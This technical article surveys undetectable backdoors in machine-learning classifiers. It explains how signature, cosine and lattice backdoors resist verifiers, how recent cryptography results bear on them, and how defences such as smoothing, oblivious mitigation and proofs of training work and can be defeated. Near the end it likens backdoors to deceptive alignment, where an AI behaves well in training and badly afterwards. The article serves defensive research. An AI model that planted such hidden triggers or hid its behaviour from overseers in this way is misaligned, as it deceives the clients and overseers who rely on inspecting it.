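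The obfuscated network is the only construction with a proof that defeats a verifier that reads the weights and still allows honest classifiers to be robust. It assumes that honest trainers obfuscate their networks too. Nobody has shown a white-box undetectable backdoor for an ordinary training method that produces robust classifiers. By the converse argument, a method that allowed such a backdoor would have to produce classifiers whose robustness no efficient verifier can usually prove. Adversarial training of large networks is the obvious candidate.

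### One-way functions and broken signature schemes

The simple parity backdoor defeats verifiers that can only query the classifier, and it needs no hardness assumption. No discovery about a particular cipher or signature scheme would therefore help those verifiers. Signatures require one-way functions, and they also protect the backdoor against people who read the weights or have seen backdoored inputs.

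Such discoveries could still break a particular signature backdoor. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that the weaknesses their unreleased models had found were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla had announced two days earlier that they would move away from P-256, a standard based on elliptic curves. Ed25519, one of the two schemes in the working image backdoor, also uses elliptic curves, so it may be affected too.

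A backdoor's creator could switch to a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. These signatures are large, about 63,000 bits in the smallest standard version, but they would fit in the lowest bits of an ImageNet photograph. Ruling out every signature backdoor of this kind would require showing that one-way functions don't exist. A proof that P equals NP would show this, but whether P equals NP is still unknown.

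### Structured and unstructured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, based on the work of unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. In ordinary LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients, so 256 equations in 256 unknowns contain 65,536 coefficients. In a structured version called Ring-LWE, each equation reuses the previous one's coefficients, shifted by one place, with a sign change for the coefficient that wraps around, so 256 random numbers determine all 65,536. Module-LWE combines several such blocks. ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, two US standards for post-quantum cryptography, depend on it.

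The structure saves space but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. A group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Ignoring polynomial factors, it gives the algorithm's running time as

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the size of each block and $k$, the rank, is related to the number of blocks. For a fixed $k$, this grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$. If the exponent were just $\log_2 n$, an attack at $n=1{,}024$ would take $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{1024}$.

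The actual exponent is much larger. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. These standards also keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by raising $k$. Hours before the papers appeared, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his later update, which points out that the cost is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The threat to encryption may therefore depend on whether someone can improve how the cost grows with the rank.

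CLWE's hardness rests on arbitrary lattices, which need not have such structure. The backdoor also couldn't easily use structured lattices, because an honest trainer draws each feature's weights independently, and a tester would notice if one feature's weights were a shifted copy of another's.

Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no improved classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, the company said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its overall confidence in unstructured ones. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. CIRG considers the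 findings meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. One company's failure to find an attack is modest evidence, but it is stronger because the same effort succeeded against structured lattices.

The attack on the HAWK signature scheme in July fits this pattern. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that Claude found an unexploited symmetry in the lattice HAWK uses. The resulting attack still takes exponential time and doesn't apply to lattices in general.

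Two 2026 papers also raised doubts about the hardness of unstructured lattice problems. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* by fprox describes an August manuscript in which Daniel Simon presented a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem closely tied to general lattice problems. The article now links to a refutation and says the cryptography is not broken. In September, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave a classical algorithm for unstructured LWE that takes about $2^{cn/\ln\ln n}$ steps for some constant $c$. At $n=1{,}000$, $\ln\ln n$ is only 1.9, so this is far from polynomial. The algorithm also needs either unusually small errors or an unusually large modulus $q$.

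A quantum attack on arbitrary lattices would weaken the case that CLWE is hard, even if nobody had a quantum computer. The original argument shows that an efficient CLWE solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems. If such an algorithm already existed, this result would no longer be a reason to think CLWE is hard. The later reduction from ordinary LWE would still protect the backdoor against classical testers, as long as LWE remained hard for classical computers.

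Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, welcomed the research. He said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only such attempts would increase trust in it. Aaronson told NPR that cryptography was in a period of enormous volatility. Both views seem reasonable. A backdoor's creator has particular reason to worry about volatility, because a classifier may stay in use for years and a client who keeps a copy can test it again whenever a better algorithm appears.

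### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month. Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a verification problem for a ReLU network, so the hypothesis had been a reason to think that complete verification takes exponential time on some networks. The refutation removes that reason, although verification is still NP-complete.

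The backdoor proofs rely on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves certain problems, rather than on the hypothesis. An algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still much slower than polynomial time. Planted clique, the problem behind the ReLU backdoor, can already be solved in less than exponential time. The largest group of mutual friends that arises by chance among $n$ people has only about $2\log_2 n$ members, so checking every slightly larger group finds the planted one in about $n^{2\log_2 n}$ steps.

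By a rough calculation, the new algorithms help little in practice against one-way functions. Suppose a computer needs 100,000 logic gates to compute a function with a 128-bit secret input. Written as a 3-SAT formula, the problem of finding the secret has around $N=100{,}000$ variables. If the improved algorithm took $2^{N/\sqrt{\log_2 N}}$ steps, it would need about $2^{24{,}500}$, whereas trying every secret takes $2^{128}$.

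Lattice problems are a little more exposed. CIRG mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation and run in slightly subexponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with extensive prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives one such attack on Ring-LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones. It also describes extensions to unstructured LWE and general lattice problems. All of these results depend on stated hypotheses, and the method starts to work only at astronomical sizes. Even if the hypotheses hold, the attacks don't give a polynomial-time test for the CLWE backdoor.

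### Hardness at the size of a real network

An asymptotic proof describes what happens as a problem grows, so it can mislead in either direction about a network of a given size. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, makes this point about encryption. The new quantum algorithm is faster only for extremely large $n$, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024, so the result does not affect current systems.

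For backdoors, the risk is often the opposite, that a problem that is hard in the limit can be easy at the size someone uses. In the earlier example of 40 planted friends among 10,000 people, a computer can go through all of the roughly $6.5\times10^{12}$ groups of four mutual friends. Four members of the planted group have about 625 friends in common by chance, plus the other 36 members. Known methods can pick out those 36, because they find a planted group once it is larger than about the square root of the number of people being searched, here 26. A large computing cluster could finish the search, even though planted clique may have no polynomial-time algorithm.

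The cosine backdoor faces the same difficulty on small inputs. The smallest version of ML-KEM works in 512 dimensions. If a backdoor needed about that many to be secure, its key would change 512 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and have an ℓ2 length of at least 45. On the same scale, inputs 0.5 apart are already unrelated. With 15 dimensions, the key could be as short as 8, but a tester could probably recover it on an ordinary computer. The creator of a signature backdoor can use a scheme that cryptographers have already tested at a practical size.

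The converse argument doesn't depend on asymptotics. If a sound verifier certifies 66% of images on networks of a given size, it has an advantage of 0.66 at that size against any backdoor that works on every image with a perturbation within the radius.

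## 2022 to 2026: neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't tell whether a classifier has a backdoor may still be able to make any backdoor useless by applying a procedure to every classifier, backdoored or not. The researcher Or Zamir compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

### Averaging over noise

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one such procedure in the 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors. It is a form of randomised smoothing for a function $h$ whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and it averages the outputs over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of taking the most common label. For the resulting function $\bar h$, they prove that

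$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\;\le\;\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

Like the smoothing certificates, this holds for any $h$, even one an attacker wrote. About 1,500 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence, however large the network is.

The signature backdoor changes a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.09 in ℓ2. With $\sigma=0.25$, a change of that size can move the average by at most 1.4, which is too little to turn +1 into −1. In practice the average should barely move, because the signature sits in the lowest bit of each pixel value and noise of 0.25 shifts a pixel by about 64 brightness levels. The noise destroys the signature in practically every copy, so the average reflects the original classifier.

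The second half of the theorem concerns accuracy. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over some region, and the true value changes by at most $L$ per unit of ℓ2 distance. Then

$$\text{error}(\bar h)\;\le\;\text{error}(h)+2L\sigma\sqrt d$$

where the error is the average distance from the true value and $d$ is the number of input numbers. The $\sqrt d$ appears because noise moves an input by about $\sigma\sqrt d$ in total, or about 14 for a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.25$.

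This guarantee is weak for images. Two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most $\sqrt d$ apart, so a true value that ranges from −1 to +1 must have $L$ of at least $2/\sqrt d$. The theorem then allows an extra error of at least $4\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.25$ that is 1.0, and a function that always returned 0 would also stay within that error. The client can instead measure the smoothed function's accuracy on held-out data, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, since the first half of the theorem needs no assumptions about the data.

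### Two ways to defeat smoothing

The key holder can overcome smoothing with a larger perturbation. Smoothing protects only against changes that are small compared with the noise, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to withstand it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code would let the signature survive the noise. For example, if the attacker spreads one bit of the signature over 300 pixels, noise of 0.25 per pixel moves their average by only about 0.014. The attacker would have to protect the signed message in a similar way, and the total change to the image would be larger. Increasing the noise to block these larger changes eventually makes the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

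The trainer can also plant an error that covers every input near a chosen one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority that buys a classifier to flag fraudulent returns. The seller has secretly blacklisted certain people, so the classifier flags their returns regardless of content. If it labels everything near one victim's return as fraud, all the noisy copies of that return get the same wrong label, and smoothing makes the error stable. Under the radius formula for smoothed classifiers, the victim's return would get the largest certified radius that the sample size permits.

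Testing on held-out returns won't reveal the blacklist, because hardly any of them fall near a blacklisted return. A trainer couldn't corrupt the classifier's behaviour around every return without ruining its accuracy, but a blacklist only requires corrupting it around a few.

### Learning an answer without asking for it

Smoothing fails on the blacklist because all its queries are close to the input in question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the suspect classifier at inputs that each look random, and work out the answer from those. They call a procedure of this kind a secure mitigator if it meets three conditions:

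- Its answers are almost the same as those of an ideal classifier that depends only on the data, whichever accurate classifier the trainer supplied.
- Its answers are accurate on average.
- It costs much less than training a new classifier.

In the strictest version of the first condition, the total variation distance between the cleaned classifier and the ideal one is negligible, so even a tester with unlimited time couldn't tell from the cleaned classifier what the trainer had supplied. A weaker version, for real-valued outputs, requires each answer to be within a set distance of the ideal classifier's answer. The ideal classifier may still make mistakes, but the trainer can't influence where they occur.

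The suspect classifier must be accurate on average, which the client can check with held-out data. The true labels must also follow a known kind of pattern, but the client usually has to assume that they do.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 7, in which every number is replaced by its remainder after division by 7. The true rule is $f(x)=3x+2$. The client knows that the rule is linear but not what the 3 and the 2 are, and wants $f(4)$. The trainer may have corrupted the answer at 4, so the client asks elsewhere:

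1. Pick a random step, say 2.
2. Query the classifier one step and two steps from 4. These inputs are 6 and 8, and 8 is 1 modulo 7.
3. Receive the answers 6 and 5.
4. Extrapolate back to 4 along the line: $2\cdot 6-5=7$, which is 0 modulo 7.

This is correct, since $3\cdot4+2=14$ is also 0 modulo 7.

Each query, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the seven inputs. The trainer therefore can't prepare false answers for these queries without making the classifier often wrong. If only the answer at 4 is false, the method fails only when the random step is 0, one time in seven. If only the answer at 6 is false, it fails for steps 1 and 2. The client repeats the procedure with new random steps and takes the most common result. Even if two of the seven steps fail, the result after 101 repetitions is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

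The method becomes useful when the input consists of many numbers. Alam and Saalmann describe the general version, in which the true rule is a polynomial of degree $d$ and the client queries $d+1$ points on a random line through the input. It works if the classifier is wrong on at most a fraction $1/(3(d+1))$ of inputs. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables can have 176,851 coefficients, but along any line it has only four, so each attempt needs only four queries.

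### Real numbers and decision trees

Real numbers don't wrap around as numbers modulo 7 do, so a few steps from the input may lead outside the region where the data lies. For data spread evenly over a convex region, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed how to pick two points on a line through the input so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. The points are usually far from the input. If the region is a ball in $n$ dimensions centred on the input, only a fraction $2^{-n}$ of its volume lies within half the radius, so both points are almost always near the surface.

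Extrapolating to an input from two points that are far from it but close to each other magnifies errors by a factor of about $n$. For a linear rule with $n = 100$ input numbers, getting an answer within 0.1 of the ideal one requires a suspect model within 0.00005 of the true value at most points. The client needs no labelled data for the correction, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take at least on the order of $n$ labelled examples.

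The trainer can still choose where the answer falls within that margin of 0.1. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a second version of the method removes this influence on average. It uses clean examples to estimate the bias the trainer introduced, then subtracts it. The magnification also falls from about $n$ to about $n^{0.9}$, or from 100 to 63 for 100 inputs, ignoring constants.

For polynomials of degree $d$, the errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$. With 100 inputs and degree 3, that factor is 729 million, again ignoring constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of order $n^{\Omega(d)}$ is unavoidable in a closely related setting, so the method seems practical only for rules that are linear or nearly linear.

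They also give a method that produces an entire clean classifier, for data whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs. In a shallow decision tree, every nonzero weight is fairly large. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin finds the large weights by querying the classifier. If the suspect classifier is close enough to the true rule, the client gets the same list of products whatever the trainer did. The client then estimates each weight again from clean data, so the new classifier keeps only the list of products from the suspect one.

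"Close enough" is a strict condition. For a tree of depth 7 with 128 inputs, the theorem requires the suspect classifier to be wrong on fewer than two in a million combinations of inputs. It also assumes that every combination is equally likely. A bank's loan classifier would meet neither condition.

### Why this doesn't yet work for photographs

To apply the method to a photograph, the client would need other pictures that each look like a random photograph and whose correct labels together determine the label of the first. The answers at 6 and 1 determine $f(4)$, but the labels of two random photographs, such as "dog" and "truck", don't help to label a third. Drawing a line through image space doesn't help either, because the point halfway between two photographs is a double exposure, which doesn't look like a random photograph.

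No one seems to have found a usable structure in images, though nobody has proved that they lack one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader families of real-world data have such a structure. They show that some structure is necessary. If the labels follow no pattern, the answer at one input gives no information about any other, and cleaning a classifier by querying it takes about as much data as learning from scratch. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) lists two further open questions: whether natural language has a suitable structure, and whether this approach can be combined with smoothing.

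### Proofs of honest training

The client could also try to prevent the backdoor by requiring the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Cryptographers have designed short proofs called zk-SNARKs for such statements. They are quick to check and reveal only that the statement is true. If the client's data is private, the client and trainer can train the classifier with secure two-party computation, which hides the data from the trainer.

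A proof of this kind would rule out the signature backdoor, since the agreed program doesn't add a signature verifier to the network. The cosine backdoor needs only tampered random numbers, so the proof has to cover those too. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this:

- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it drew them correctly.
- A group of servers generates them jointly, and at least one server is honest.

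In the third case, each server can commit to a secret number before seeing the others' numbers. The servers then reveal their numbers and add them modulo some large number. One honest server is enough to make the total random, provided no server can back out after seeing the other numbers.

The main practical obstacle is that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Researchers are trying to make such proofs efficient, but Vafa says there is "still a long way to go" because good models are so large.

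A proof of honest training wouldn't prevent data poisoning, even if the proof took little compute to produce. If the trainer supplies the training images and some have a white square and a false label, honest training on those images produces the backdoor, and the proof is still valid. Vafa explains that cryptography can force a cheating party to follow a protocol but can't control that party's inputs.

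Proofs of training also do little for a client who is buying expertise. A client that only rents computing power can write the training program itself and have the provider prove that it ran that program. The bank hired Snoogle partly because it doesn't know how to train a classifier, so it has no program of its own for Snoogle to run. If Snoogle writes the program, the proof shows only that Snoogle ran what it wrote. The bank could pay an independent expert to review the program, which is at least easier to read than millions of weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case for future work.

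### A game between attacker and defender

Smoothing and oblivious defence each work for particular kinds of data. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask more generally which classes of functions anyone can defend. Their defender examines one input while the classifier is in use, and has to decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. With two possible labels, a defender who recognises a changed answer can also correct it. The game has four steps:

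1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A referee draws a random input $x^*$ to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the class that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and $x^*$, with equal probability, and must say which.

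The defender sees the function's full description. The referee has to draw the trigger $x^*$ after the attacker has fixed $f$. Otherwise the attacker could start from a function with an odd answer at $x^*$ and "plant" a backdoor by removing that answer, and the defender couldn't tell which of the two functions was the original.

If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best defender wins with probability

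$$1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)$$

or one half if that is larger. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' answers on the input in question. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no changed answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer. The defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote, and wins about 98.5% of the time.

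This result shows what is possible, but the method would be a poor choice for a client with a large network. The general learning algorithm takes exponential time. The defence is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, but the proof still requires more than 900 votes to reach 99% confidence, each with a newly learned function. A client with enough computing power to do this would not need Snoogle.

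Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Their attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose answers look random, and flips the function's answer at the trigger. The defender can't predict the right answer there from the answers on other inputs, and the obfuscation hides the place where the circuit treats the trigger as a special case.

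Decision trees show that defending can be much easier than learning. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and answers at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after $k$ questions receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has less than a 0.05% chance of needing more than 20 questions. A backdoor that changes fewer than one answer in $2^{40}$ must send its trigger to a leaf more than 20 questions deep, unless the original tree already sent it to one. So the defender only has to count the questions and reject the input if there are more than 20.

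Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. They doubt that learning a replacement function would help in that case, since similar learning produced the problem. They have more hope for defences that examine how the function reached its answer, as the one for decision trees does.

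The game doesn't describe the loan classifier exactly, because Snoogle can choose which applications to alter, whereas the game draws the trigger at random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker pick the input but not the data. Both papers find that defence requires structure, either in the class of functions or in the true labels.

In 2025 Grzegorz Głuch and Shafi Goldwasser compared detection and mitigation for adversarial inputs in general, and proved that the two are equivalent for classification. In one direction, a client with a working mitigator can detect bad inputs by comparing the mitigator's label with the classifier's and treating a disagreement as a warning. When a task has many correct outputs, as in generating text, a disagreement doesn't show that the input is bad. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed generative tasks for which mitigation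 is possible and detection is not. Detection here means recognising a bad input, whereas the 2022 backdoors are called undetectable because nobody can recognise a tampered classifier.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and noise in the weights

Fine-tuning and pruning need much less computation than these methods but come with no guarantee. The signature backdoor can survive fine-tuning because its gradients are zero. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the success of their backdoor's trigger inconsistently across networks and datasets. They conclude that fine-tuning is unreliable on its own and recommend more research on neutralising backdoors without detecting them.

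A client who fine-tunes a classifier also can't tell whether this removed the backdoor, because checking whether the trigger still works requires having the trigger. Testing the classifier afterwards doesn't help, since fine-tuning followed by an efficient test is itself an efficient test, and the proof of undetectability covers every efficient test.

Pruning removes weights or units that ordinary inputs barely use, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. It mostly failed against Eggen and colleagues' backdoor, which relies on a direction the network already uses for ordinary inputs.

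Random noise in the weights may work better against backdoors that depend on precise arithmetic. By a rough calculation, adding noise of 0.025 to each weight in the cosine network's hidden layer would shift the phase by about 0.025 turns for an input of length 1, which should change few labels. For a key of length 20, the phases would shift by random amounts of about half a turn. The key would then scramble the features instead of reversing them, and flip about half the labels, as any random change of that size does.

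The backdoor of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa relies on a pattern that almost cancels out in the first layer. If the client adds noise to the weights equal to 1% of their typical size, the pattern should move that layer's output about 1% as far as a random pattern of the same size would. The key would still work for approximate matches, but an outsider can already do about as well by rounding an exact fractional solution to whole numbers.
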